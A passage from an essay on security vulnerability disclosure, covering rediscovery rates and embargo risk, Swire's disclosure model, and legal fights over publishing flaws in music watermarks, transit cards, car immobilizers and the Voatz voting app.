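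Two studies in 2017 used much more data. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had developed and collected them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile in a year. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are rediscovered within a year. The count of duplicates doesn't depend on Schneier's opinion, though he had been on one side of the dispute since 2001.

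The gap between 5.7 and 20 percent has several likely causes. People who stockpile exploits want flaws that will last, so they have reason to prefer those that others are unlikely to find. Browser makers, by contrast, receive reports from many people who search the same code with similar automatic tools, often for a reward. The two studies also counted different events. RAND could count a rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public, so it would have missed a criminal or a spy agency that found the flaw and said nothing. Herr and his co-authors could count duplicates only when both finders reported to the vendor, and people have little reason to report a flaw after the fix is out.

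A vendor needs to know how often attackers find a flaw that an honest researcher has reported, and neither number measures this. Duplicate reports come largely from honest people, so they indicate how often attackers find the same flaws only if attackers search the same code with about the same skill and effort.

### The risk in a 90-day embargo

Even a rough rate helps in judging how long an embargo should last. If attackers find a particular flaw at a constant rate *r* per day, the chance that they have found it by day *T* is

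1 − exp(−*rT*).

The daily rate *r* is −ln(1 − *p*)/365, where *p* is the yearly percentage written as a fraction. At RAND's 5.7 percent a year, *r* is about 0.00016 and the risk of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4 percent. At 20 percent a year, *r* is about 0.00061 and the risk is about 5.4 percent. Over five years, the risks rise to 25 percent and 67 percent.

For a single flaw, even 5.4 percent may seem an acceptable risk in return for a working patch, but a large vendor has many flaws under embargo at once. If it has 100, it should expect attackers to find one or two of them within 90 days at the lower rate and about five at the higher.

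The formula assumes that no attacker knows of the flaw on the first day, which Bilge and Dumitraş showed is sometimes false. It also assumes a constant rate. In *Taking Stock*, 20 percent of Android flaws had a duplicate report within 90 days, almost four times what the formula gives for a yearly rate of 20 percent. Duplicates seem to arrive close together, perhaps because many people look in the same place after a new tool or a new piece of code appears. If attackers follow the same pattern, the first weeks of an embargo are riskier than the formula implies.

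Leaks add to the risk, because a vendor's staff and partners learn of the flaw during the embargo. Other factors lower it, because some finders are honest and an attacker who finds a flaw may never manage to exploit it. The formula estimates only the chance that an attacker knows of the flaw, not the harm, which could range from one stolen mailbox to a worm. Using it today would require a current rediscovery rate, since AI tools may have made rediscovery much faster since 2025.

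### Swire's model

Swire's 2004 model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, and names each of the four combinations.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain: secrecy serves little purpose | Open source: publish |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell chosen defenders |

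Swire also explained that a hidden defense works best when it is strong against a first attack, attacks are few, and attackers learn little from each attempt and don't share what they learn. It also helps if the defenders can change the defense before the next attempt. Software sold to the public meets few of these conditions, since attackers can practice on their own copies and the vendor needs weeks to change the defense.

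A flaw without a patch usually falls under information sharing. The studies of attacks suggest that publication would help attackers, but the vendor needs the details to write a fix. Other defenders may need them too if they can block the attack in the meantime. An embargo does this by limiting the details to the vendor and perhaps a few other firms. It leaves out most users, which is why Levy could call Microsoft's coalition a cartel.

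Once the patch is out, publishing the details still helps defenders but helps skilled attackers less, because they can work out the flaw from the patch. The flaw is then closer to the open-source case, although unskilled attackers still gain from a ready-made exploit. The same shift can happen before the patch is released if attackers are already using the flaw and users have some way to protect themselves.

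## Copyright law: the Princeton watermark paper and later cases

Swire's model treats the vendor and its customers as defenders on the same side, but their interests conflicted in the best-known early dispute under section 1201 of the DMCA. Record companies wanted to stop customers from copying music. A group of academics had worked out how to remove the protection, and their findings did not endanger anyone who bought a disc.

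### A contest to break music watermarks

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a group of more than 180 companies, including record labels and electronics makers, that wanted a common way to control the copying of digital music. One method was the watermark, an inaudible signal added to a recording. A compliant player detects the signal and blocks any playing or copying that the label forbids. If somebody removes the signal without spoiling the sound, the player no longer enforces those limits.

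On September 6, 2000, SDMI invited the public to attack the technologies it was considering. The prize was up to $10,000, according to LLRX's *Court Decisions Tilt DMCA Balance Away From Libraries, Users* (2001). For each watermark, SDMI supplied one recording with and without the mark, and a second recording from which contestants had to remove the mark. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001) describes attacks on four watermarks and two other technologies, carried out without any documentation of how the technologies worked.

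Edward Felten of Princeton led the team, whose members came from Princeton, Rice University and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. The columnist Livingston reported the team's announcement that it had broken all four watermarks. SDMI disputed this, and no court ever decided who was right. If the team's claim is correct, secrecy had protected the designs for about a month against people with samples to study, although a pirate might not have had the unmarked version for comparison. According to a post on the news site Slashdot, contestants had to keep their results secret to qualify for the money. The team declined the money and wrote a paper.

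### The letter of April 2001

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) gave the industry's account in a court filing, *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2001). On March 31, 2001, Felten sent the paper to Verance, which made one of the watermarks, almost four weeks before the team was due to present it at a workshop in Pittsburgh. Joseph Winograd, Verance's chief technology officer, asked Felten to leave out detailed measurements, such as frequencies, because he thought they would help people strip the watermark without adding to the science. Culp drew a similar distinction between describing a flaw and teaching an attack.

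On April 9 the industry asked for much more. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001), writing as SDMI's secretary on RIAA letterhead, urged Felten to withdraw the paper, make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed, and avoid discussing confidential information in public. He sent copies of the letter to the workshop's program chair, to the Navy captain who commanded the chair's laboratory, and to two Princeton officials.

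The argument for applying a law about bypassing locks to an academic paper had two steps. The first relied on the contest's rules. Contestants had to accept an online agreement in which SDMI waived some of its rights, including possible DMCA claims, over attacks on the supplied samples during the contest. Oppenheim argued that the agreement did not expressly allow contestants to publish their results, and that anyone who published them therefore lost this protection.

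The second step was to treat the paper as a bypassing tool banned by section 1201. According to the team's lawyer, a lawyer for Verance called it a recipe for getting around technical protections. On this reading, a paper that explains a flaw more precisely is easier to call a bypassing tool.

Oppenheim wrote about harm to the watermark, its owners' commercial interests and copyrighted music, but did not claim that publication would endanger listeners. The companies still had a serious argument. The RIAA pointed out that digital copies are perfect and spread so fast that a lawsuit against one pirate comes too late. Verance's watermark was already in use on DVD-Audio discs, and a label can't patch a disc it has sold. A short embargo would not have helped the companies much, because they needed the method to stay secret for as long as people used the discs.

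Two weeks of negotiation followed, and Rice hired outside lawyers. The program chair removed the paper, but a higher committee reinstated it the next day. The team still withdrew it on April 26, the day of the planned talk. Felten read a statement at the workshop, *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), saying that the authors would not expose themselves, their employers and the organizers to litigation. The same day, the RIAA and SDMI announced that they had never intended to sue. The RIAA's general counsel, Cary Sherman, later called the letter "far too strong and threatening".

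### A lawsuit without a ruling on the law

On June 6 the team and USENIX, an association that runs computer research conferences, sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, represented the team. The plaintiffs asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they could publish the paper and that the DMCA violated the constitutional right to free speech.

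The industry replied that it had no objection to the papers. The two sides drafted an agreement saying so, but the companies refused to sign unless the researchers also dropped the case. In August Scott Craver, a member of the team, presented the paper at a USENIX conference in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the organizations that had tried to suppress the paper to keep trying.

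Judge Garrett Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the case on November 28. The *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) records his reasons. Federal courts may decide only real disputes, and the companies had promised repeatedly not to sue over the existing papers. He could not rule on papers not yet written. The researchers had compared themselves to Galileo, but Brown thought they were more like Don Quixote, who took windmills for giants.

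The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Judge Denies Scientists' Free Speech Rights* (2001) criticized the judge for dismissing the case after less than 25 minutes of debate. The researchers decided not to appeal, and the foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) explained that they would take the government and the industry at their word.

The judge had a point about the timing, since the companies disclaimed any plan to sue almost six weeks before the researchers sued. But that assurance came on the day the talk was scheduled, after more than two weeks of pressure on the authors and their universities. The letter delayed the presentation by almost four months, and the companies never had to prove that the DMCA covered the paper. The delay probably did little to protect the watermarks, because the paper was already on the internet, as the companies told the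 court.

### Why the exemptions reassured few researchers

Section 1201 exempts encryption research and security testing only under strict conditions. Encryption researchers must have obtained their copy of the work lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission before bypassing its protection. A court also considers their training or employment, whether they notified the copyright owner, and whether the way they published advanced knowledge or encouraged infringement. Security testers need authorization from the owner or operator of the computer they test.

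Neither exemption fitted the watermark team well. The law defines encryption as scrambling information with a mathematical formula, which a watermark does not do. The security testing exemption covers access to computers, but the team was studying music files. Researchers who did seem to qualify might still have to prove it in court after being sued. Judge Brown mentioned both exemptions but, on whether they would apply in a prosecution, said, "I don't know. I can't speculate."

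The U.S. Department of Justice (2001) read the law more generously, arguing that section 1201 did not cover the team's work because the team wanted to strengthen copy protection and had not designed its programs mainly to get at protected music. But the department added in a footnote that academic work was not automatically immune, and that it could decide for itself what anyone's real purpose was.

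The criminal penalties apply only to violations for commercial advantage or private gain. The team's lawyer told the court that this worried Felten because *Scientific American*, which paid its authors, had invited him to write an article. The U.S. Department of Justice doubted that he was afraid to write a general account, since he had already published a detailed one of how to defeat a watermark in current use.

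Other researchers did withhold their findings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* summarizes a sworn statement by Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had found severe flaws in HDCP, an Intel system that protects digital video on its way to a screen. He refused to publish the details because he sometimes traveled to the United States and feared a lawsuit or arrest. HDCP's weakness became public that November anyway, when other cryptographers published an attack on it.

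### Sklyarov and SnoSoft

Ferguson had a recent arrest to worry about. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer and graduate student, in Las Vegas after he spoke at the DEF CON hacker conference about the weak protection of e-books. Adobe, which made one of the e-book formats, had complained to the FBI. The charges were about a program he had helped write for his employer, ElcomSoft, which sold it to the public. The program removed limits on copying and printing Adobe e-books. Judge Brown called the difference between this case and the Princeton paper "night and day".

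Adobe soon withdrew its support for the prosecution. In December prosecutors allowed Sklyarov to go home in return for his testimony, and a year later a California jury acquitted ElcomSoft. A conviction required proof that the company broke the law willfully, so the acquittal did not establish that the program was legal. The program did not expose readers to attack, so the prosecution protected only publishers' control over copying.

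Hewlett-Packard (HP) had a better claim to be protecting users. In July 2002 a researcher with the group SnoSoft posted to Bugtraq an exploit for HP's Tru64 Unix operating system that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. An HP vice president wrote to SnoSoft, citing the DMCA and the CFAA, and warned of fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison.

The working exploit put HP's customers at risk, and even Schneier thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use ones. But HP sent its letter after the exploit was public, so it could only punish the people responsible or discourage future publication. Section 1201 was also an odd choice, since the exploit was meant to take over a computer and HP was not mainly worried about people copying its software. HP backed down within days and said it would not use the DMCA to stifle research that helped its customers.

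### Asking 75 companies for permission

These cases show that companies sometimes made threats, but not how many researchers gave up. In 2014 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed a DMCA exemption for security research, arguing that supporters had offered very little evidence of researchers turning down good-faith work because of the law. It also said that almost all software companies already had ways of working with outside researchers.

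Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues tested both claims at the University of California, San Diego, and published the results in 2017 as *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They recruited two well-known academics and two established independent researchers, who emailed 75 makers of consumer technology to ask permission to test a product and perhaps bypass its security. Three other researchers agreed to help but withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation by companies. About half the requests mentioned the DMCA. If a company ignored the email, all but one of the researchers sent a letter to its lawyers.

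| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gave permission | 15 |
| Refused | 5 |
| Replied but never gave a definite answer | 10 |
| Replied, but the researchers ended the exchange, usually because the company wanted a phone call | 6 |
| Did not reply | 39 |

Only 36 companies, or 48 percent, replied. Of the 15 that gave permission, all but two set conditions. Most wanted advance notice of any findings, four wanted control over what the researcher published, and two required a confidentiality agreement. One company that refused said it would not waive its rights under the DMCA.

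Academics got permission much more often than independent researchers, in 13 of 33 cases compared with 2 of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This main comparison left out exchanges that the researchers had ended and companies that might never have received the request. Mentioning the DMCA made no statistically significant difference, though the paper gives conflicting counts for that comparison.

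The experiment measured how hard it is to get legal protection beforehand. Its results contradict the trade group's claim that the industry has smooth procedures for outsiders, at least in consumer technology. They are weaker evidence that companies are hostile, because an employee may ignore a stranger's email for many reasons, and a lawyer who won't waive a company's rights in advance may not intend to sue anyone.

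Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also studied whether legal risk changes what researchers do by surveying people who had posted to security mailing lists. Of the 1,369 people invited, 110 researchers gave usable answers. Of these, 38 percent agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular product. The survey also covered four other obstacles, such as a lack of computing equipment, to avoid leading people toward that answer. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the others.

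About half of the respondents had feared legal action, and roughly a quarter of all respondents had changed or avoided a project because of it. Twenty-two percent had received a legal threat, and two people had been sued. One person had destroyed the notes from a project, and another had kept a flaw secret for a decade without reporting it to the vendor.

This is good evidence that a chilling effect exists, but not of how large it is. Only 8 percent of those invited gave usable answers, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to respond. On the other hand, the invitations went to people who still posted to security mailing lists, so the survey would have missed anyone a threat had driven out of the field. The questions also covered legal action in general, and respondents mentioned computer-crime law and license terms, so the results don't show how much of the fear came from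 the DMCA.

Lists of known cases probably miss most threats. As of July 2026, the public archive *Research Threats* had 75 confirmed incidents worldwide, yet 24 people in this small survey alone had been threatened.

### Corellium and Newag

In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones that researchers use to look for flaws. A federal court in Florida found in December 2020 that Corellium's copying of the iPhone's operating system could be fair use, a lawful exception to copyright. Corellium could still be liable under section 1201 for bypassing the locks on that software. A researcher may therefore have a right to copy a program and still face a claim for bypassing its locks. The two companies settled the section 1201 claim in 2021.

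The dispute over Newag, a Polish train maker, began when SPS Mieczkowski, an independent workshop, could not restart several Newag trains it had serviced. The workshop hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to examine the trains' software. The researchers presented some of their findings at a hacker congress in Germany on December 27, 2023.

The researchers said that the software would make a train disable itself under certain conditions. According to *Research Threats*, some locks depended on the train's location or how long it had stood still. Others were triggered by the replacement of a part, and one train had a lock set to trigger on November 21, 2021. The researchers concluded that the locks were meant to deter Newag's competitors from repairing its trains.

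Newag denied ever building deliberate failures into its software. It called the accusation slander by a competitor and alleged that SPS wanted to avoid contractual penalties of up to $500,000 for failing to complete the servicing. SPS's financial interest in blaming the manufacturer is a reason to check the findings independently, but it doesn't make them false.

Newag sued the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition in June 2024, and for defamation and unfair competition that September. The copyright claim concerns their use of Newag's code, so Newag could in principle win it even if every lock they described was real. The court is more likely to examine whether the findings are true in the defamation case. A Polish civic group, Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, classified both suits as attempts to silence public criticism. Both were still in progress in May 2025, and the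 July 2026 edition of *Research Threats* listed no judgment in either.

In December 2023 Newag warned that hacking train control software endangered rail traffic, and it notified the Polish rail regulator. Careless changes to such software could hurt people, and a regulator has good reason to ask what someone changed. But the researchers' talk described locks that stopped trains from running, and keeping those locks secret would not have made passengers safer. If the findings are right, secrecy mainly protected Newag's repair business, while railways lost the use of trains they had bought.

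## Court orders: travel cards in 2008, car keys in 2013

The record companies and Newag were protecting their businesses. Between 2008 and 2013, other companies gave courts in the Netherlands, the United States and England a stronger reason to keep flaws secret. The flaws were in travel cards, door passes and car keys that millions of people already carried, and the companies said criminals would use the published details to ride free, enter buildings or steal cars.

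This argument is strongest for hardware that nobody can patch. Fixing a flaw in a chip's design means replacing every card, and sometimes every reader, so attackers can use a published description for years. If researchers are supposed to stay silent until users are safe, they should stay silent much longer about a flaw in a chip than about one in a web browser.

Cisco, which makes routers that direct internet traffic, could not use this argument in July 2005. Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, planned to show the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could take full control of a Cisco router. In April, Cisco had fixed the flaw he used, but it had not told customers how serious the flaw was. They had little reason to hurry, and many had probably not installed the fix. Cisco and Internet Security Systems, a member of Microsoft's 2001 coalition, decided to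 cancel the talk, and workers tore Lynn's slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and spoke anyway. The two companies went to a federal court in California, and the next day he agreed to an injunction against discussing the material again. Copies of the slides still spread online.

### The MIFARE Classic

Philips introduced the MIFARE Classic, a card whose chip communicates with a reader by radio, in 1994. Philips's semiconductor business later became a separate company, NXP. By NXP's figures, about 200 million of the cards were in use by 2008, roughly 85 percent of the market for contactless smart cards. Passengers paid with them on London's transport network and in a Dutch trial, and staff used them to enter offices, banks, ministries and military bases.

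The card and the reader use a cipher called CRYPTO1 to prove to each other that they hold the same secret key. NXP kept the cipher's design secret, which Kerckhoffs had advised against. The key was also short, at 48 bits, which allows about 280 trillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days, and there are 256 times as many 56-bit keys as 48-bit ones.

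Two teams worked out the cipher by different routes. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker congress in Berlin that they had peeled a chip layer by layer and reconstructed part of the design from its circuits. They withheld some findings for fear of legal action, according to *The Fall of a Tiny Star* (Garcia and Jacobs, 2016), an account by two members of the other team. That team, at Radboud University in Nijmegen, recorded and studied the radio messages between cards and readers. One of its devices cost about €40 in parts. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reported that the team could recover a key from a genuine reader with less than a second of computation on an ordinary computer. The team could then copy a card, or restore one to an earlier state, such as before its owner had spent the balance.

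The Nijmegen team first cloned a card on Friday, March 7, 2008, and used it to open a secured door at their own university. Bart Jacobs, who led the group, called the university's chairman, who told the government that day. Two government cryptographers came to check the result on Saturday, and that weekend the authorities tightened access to sensitive buildings. The team told NXP on Sunday and warned the public on Wednesday, withholding the full details, which it planned to publish several months later. NXP complained that even the warning helped malicious hackers.

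NXP was friendly at first. Its Dutch director, Fred Rausch, brought a bottle of wine to a meeting on March 14 and offered to cooperate under a confidentiality agreement. Jacobs refused to sign because the agreement might have stopped him from speaking to journalists or members of parliament. NXP then asked the team to wait until 2010. The researchers planned to present their paper at a conference in Málaga in October, seven months after telling the company.

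In June Rausch wrote to Jacobs that the paper violated NXP's intellectual property, would endanger systems that used the card, and might make its publishers accomplices to crime. He said NXP would hold them liable for the damage. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date and that NXP did not accept. NXP sued both the university and Jacobs personally.

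A judge in Arnhem heard the case on July 10, behind closed doors at NXP's request, and ruled for the university on July 18. He also lifted a temporary order that had kept the researchers from speaking, according to Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008). He relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* explains that a court may restrict such speech only if someone convincingly shows a pressing social need. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reported that the judge found freedom of speech outweighed NXP's commercial interests. According to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), he also thought the university had acted with due care.

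The judge also held that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a faulty chip, not from the article. Schneier (2008) called this "exactly right" in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*. But this reasoning is too simple, because a burglary may need both a bad lock and somebody who knows how to open it. If a thief learned the method from a paper, the paper contributed. The judge's stronger reasons were the months of notice and the public's interest in learning about the risk so that people could act on it.

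NXP's best argument was that it needed more time. Rausch said the paper would appear before the company had been able to take extra security measures, and that he wanted to prevent large-scale cloning, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). Some customers would need months to change the system, and others years. But the government's own cryptographers, who were responsible for advising on some of the buildings at risk, did not object to publication by October.

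Garcia and Jacobs suspected that NXP sued mainly to show customers, who might later claim damages, that it had tried to stop the researchers. They were parties to the dispute, but their suspicion fits a phone call that evening in which NXP's security contact congratulated Jacobs and said he hoped they could work together. Princeton CITP's *Transit Card Maker Sues Dutch University to Block Paper* offered the simpler guess that an angry executive had sued out of spite.

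An injunction would have stopped only one of the two teams from publishing. In SecureIDNews' *Nohl: NXP making ‘terrible decision’* (2008), Nohl said his group had done its work legally and without help from NXP. His group published its account at the end of July without one part of the cipher, which the Nijmegen paper supplied in October. Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* acknowledges that the Berlin talk helped its researchers, so the teams were not fully independent. An attacker with a microscope or a cheap radio could still have followed either route.

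The October paper did help people develop better attacks. Other researchers made the method faster, and one group broke a German payment system that used the card. Companies that installed card systems had called the Nijmegen team's attack impractical, saying that an attacker had to record messages from a genuine reader before copying a card. Partly in response, the team found a way to extract a key from the card alone in less than half a minute.

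The feared wave of fraud did not follow, at least on Dutch public transport. By early 2014 the system was blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and Garcia and Jacobs reported much less fraud than in the days of paper tickets. New entry gates explain part of the drop, so the comparison is weak evidence of the paper's effect. It does suggest that operators could limit the damage without replacing every card at once, because their central computers recorded journeys and could spot a card whose balance made no sense. Door entry systems have no such record unless someone builds one. Some ministries added checks at their entrances while they waited for new cards.

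### Three students in Boston

Three weeks after the Arnhem ruling, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway and buses, went to court over a talk that partly concerned the same chip. Zack Anderson, R. J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were due to speak at DEF CON on Sunday, August 10, 2008. They had studied the CharlieTicket, a paper ticket with a magnetic stripe, and the CharlieCard, which contained a MIFARE Classic. In the announcement of their talk, they asked readers if they wanted free subway rides for life and promised to release software tools.

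The MBTA had much less warning than NXP. It heard about the talk around the end of July, and on August 4 one of its police officers and an FBI agent met the students. The students agreed to write a confidential report on the flaws. On August 8 the MBTA sued them and MIT. It said the talk would seriously harm the fare system, and asked for an order that would have stopped the students from even saying that the system's security had been compromised. The students said they had always intended to leave out the details needed to copy the attack.

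Judge Douglas Woodlock held a hearing on Saturday and issued a ten-day temporary order. It barred the students from giving out information or code that would materially help anybody get around the fare system's security. He based the order on a part of the CFAA about people who damage a computer by knowingly transmitting a program or information, which he read to cover a talk to an audience. The students cancelled their talk.

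By then the slides were already public. The organizers had given attendees a disc containing them, and MIT's student newspaper posted a copy online. The MBTA had also attached the slides and the students' confidential report to its court papers, which anyone could read through the court's electronic records. While the order stopped them from explaining their work, the MBTA had made public details from the report that the students had meant to leave out of the talk.

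On August 19 a second judge, George O'Toole, refused the MBTA's request to extend the order for five more months. He thought the MBTA was unlikely to win because the part of the CFAA it relied on covered sending something harmful to a computer, not speaking to people, as the students planned to do. He based his decision on the wording of the statute, so he did not need to rule on the students' free-speech defense.

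The MBTA was treated worse than NXP in that it had only a few days' notice, which was not enough to investigate the flaws, let alone fix them. The promise of free rides and tools also gave it reason to expect the worst. The MBTA would have had a stronger case if O'Toole had asked, as the Arnhem judge did, whether the students had taken due care. But the order it obtained could not make up for the short notice once the slides were out.

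Five months might have been enough for the MBTA to improve how its machines checked paper tickets, but not to replace the CharlieCards. The MBTA dropped its suit in October, and in December the students agreed to help it improve the system. In August 2023, four teenagers described at DEF CON how they had copied and altered CharlieCards. This time the MBTA invited the researchers to explain their findings and did not sue.

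### Volkswagen's immobilizer

Two of the MIFARE researchers, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, were also involved in the 2013 case, which ended differently. With Barış Ege of Radboud University, they studied Megamos Crypto, a chip inside many car keys. The car's immobilizer keeps the engine from starting unless the chip sends the right response. Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used Megamos, according to a lawyer's blog post, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013). The researchers found weaknesses in the chip's cipher and in how some carmakers had chosen and stored the keys. They planned to present their paper in Washington in August 2013.

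The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before the conference. Volkswagen seems to have learned about the paper only the following spring. Notifying a supplier rather than its customers is a common problem with hardware, because the chipmaker may know which firms buy the chip while the researcher does not. Radboud University said its researchers had urged the manufacturer to inform its customers. If the manufacturer waited for months, Volkswagen lost that time through no fault of its own, but the researchers had not chosen to keep it uninformed.

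Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to block publication of the paper with the secret cipher in it. ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security codes* reported a fear that publication could lead to the theft of millions of vehicles. Fixing cars already on the road would have meant changing keys and parts of the immobilizer, which nobody could do over the internet.

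Part of the case depended on how the researchers had obtained the cipher. They had found it by taking apart Tango Programmer, a program for making spare car keys, rather than by opening the chip. The program had been on sale since 2009 and could be bought online. The researchers said its makers had probably reconstructed the cipher by slicing up a chip and studying it under a microscope, a process the researchers considered legal and estimated would cost about £50,000. Volkswagen argued that whoever wrote the program had probably misused confidential information.

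On June 25, 2013, Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, which would last until a full trial. English law allows a judge to restrain publication before trial only if the claimant is likely to win there. Birss thought Volkswagen met this test because the program had a murky origin and the researchers should have realized it. He recognized the high value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions of Volkswagen cars. He agreed that the public had an interest in learning that the immobilizer was weak, but thought the researchers could have revealed this in a paper without the cipher. They had declined to publish such a version. Birss dismissed their appeal to responsible disclosure, then a common name for coordinated disclosure, as self-justification.

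The University of Birmingham, where Garcia worked, said it was disappointed that the court had not upheld its defense of academic freedom and the public interest, but that it respected the decision (PropertyCasualty360, 2013). *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a summary from York University's law school in Canada, describes the ruling as a victory for Volkswagen, but the parties settled and the trial that was supposed to follow never took place. The paper appeared at the same conference in August 2015, two years late, with one sentence about a step in the chip's calculation removed.

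Birss and the Arnhem judge both had to weigh freedom of expression under the same European convention, and in both cases the researchers had given the chip maker at least seven months' notice. The judges disagreed about who was responsible for a crime that used the findings. The cases also differed in the source of the cipher. The MIFARE team had worked it out from its own measurements, so NXP had a weaker claim that anyone had broken a confidence.

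Birss had a reasonable point about the missing details, since a car owner can decide to buy a steering lock without knowing the cipher. But other cryptographers can't check a claim about a cipher they have never seen. The settlement was much closer to the researchers' position. If removing one sentence was enough to protect drivers in 2015, most of the paper could probably have appeared in 2013.

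Tango Programmer also weakens the case for the injunction. Its makers had known the cipher for years, and any criminal with the skill to take the program apart could learn it too. Such a criminal might still have missed the weaknesses, which the researchers found by studying the cipher after recovering it. The injunction therefore kept a better attack from less skilled thieves, and its value depends on how many of them could have used the paper.

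### What the delays achieved

| | MIFARE Classic | Boston fare cards | Megamos Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before planned publication | Seven months | About a week | Nine months for the chip maker, less for Volkswagen |
| Silence the company wanted | Until 2010 | Five months | Until a full trial |
| Effect of the court case | Paper appeared on schedule | Talk cancelled | Paper appeared two years late |
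| Could an update repair it? | Not the cards | Perhaps the ticket checks, not the CharlieCards | Not the keys already sold |

All of these periods were much shorter than the life of the hardware. The MIFARE Classic was still widely used in 2024, when Teuwen reported in *MIFARE Classic* that the cards had remained vulnerable through several new versions. He also described attacks on a variant that a Chinese manufacturer released in 2020 with defenses against the known methods. Even if NXP had won its delay until 2010, most of the cards' remaining years of use would have come after publication.

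A much longer delay would give others time to find the same flaw. At the rates measured for software flaws, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within two years is between 11 and 36 percent. Although chips may be harder to study than programs, these rates are probably too low for both the MIFARE Classic and Megamos. A second team had already published much of the MIFARE Classic's design, and a company was selling a program that contained the Megamos cipher.

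Secrecy can also increase the number of vulnerable devices. If a card lasts five years and its maker keeps selling it for two years because buyers don't know about the flaw, the last vulnerable card goes out of use after seven years. An immediate warning might have cut that to five. The Dutch transport card was still on trial in Rotterdam when the warning came in early 2008, so the operators could still change their plans before giving a card to almost everyone in the country.

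Publicity led the operators to act, and the government pressed them for a plan to replace the card. But by 2014 they had chosen a newer MIFARE Classic, which had a better random number generator and still used the same weak cipher.

The clearest protection came from the Nijmegen researchers' own decision to withhold details for months. Guards could tighten access to sensitive buildings in a weekend because the team had told the government privately, and other users of the card had heard the public warning months before the paper explained how to copy it. Garcia and Jacobs admitted that six months was too short to replace every card, but argued that it was long enough to review a system and add other safeguards. Some later disclosure policies also allow extra time for hardware.

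No comparable evidence exists for Volkswagen's customers. No one has published a count of cars stolen through the Megamos weaknesses, either before or after the paper appeared, so nobody can say how many thefts the two-year delay prevented. The chip maker may have used the time to help carmakers choose stronger keys for new cars. Owners of older cars had to wait until 2015 for the paper's list of models that used the chip.

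## Computer-crime accusations: Voatz, Missouri, Modern Solution

NXP and Volkswagen used civil courts, where a researcher could lose money or the right to publish. Somebody who finds a flaw in a live website or database may also face a police investigation. Computer-crime laws punish access without permission, so an organization that has left data exposed can accuse the finder of breaking in, even if the finder told nobody else.

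### The Voatz voting app

Voatz, a Boston company, made a phone app that West Virginia let some voters use in the 2018 federal elections. The company said it kept votes on a blockchain, a shared record designed to make later changes obvious. It published no formal description of the system, citing its intellectual property.

In *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, the MIT researchers Specter, Koppel and Weitzner (2020) reverse-engineered Voatz's Android app. They connected it only to an imitation server they had written, explaining that testing a working election server would have raised unacceptable legal and ethical problems.

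The researchers found that someone who controlled a voter's phone could switch off the Voatz app's malware scanner with four lines of code, then send a different vote while the screen showed the voter's own choice. Someone who could only watch the network might still learn the vote, because each encrypted ballot included the chosen candidate's full description, so its length depended on the choice. The blockchain gave little protection against whoever ran Voatz's server, because votes went to that server first.

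Voatz replied that the app was at least 27 versions old and that no election had used that version. It also objected that the researchers had guessed how its real servers worked without ever connecting to them. It accused them of bad faith and of trying to "deliberately disrupt the election process", but not of a crime.

The objection about the servers was fair for the parts of the system that Specter and colleagues could not see, though they had made assumptions in Voatz's favor about those parts. The attack on the phone and the leak through message length depended on the app itself. As for the app's age, the team had downloaded the newest version on Google's app store on January 1, about six weeks before their paper came out.

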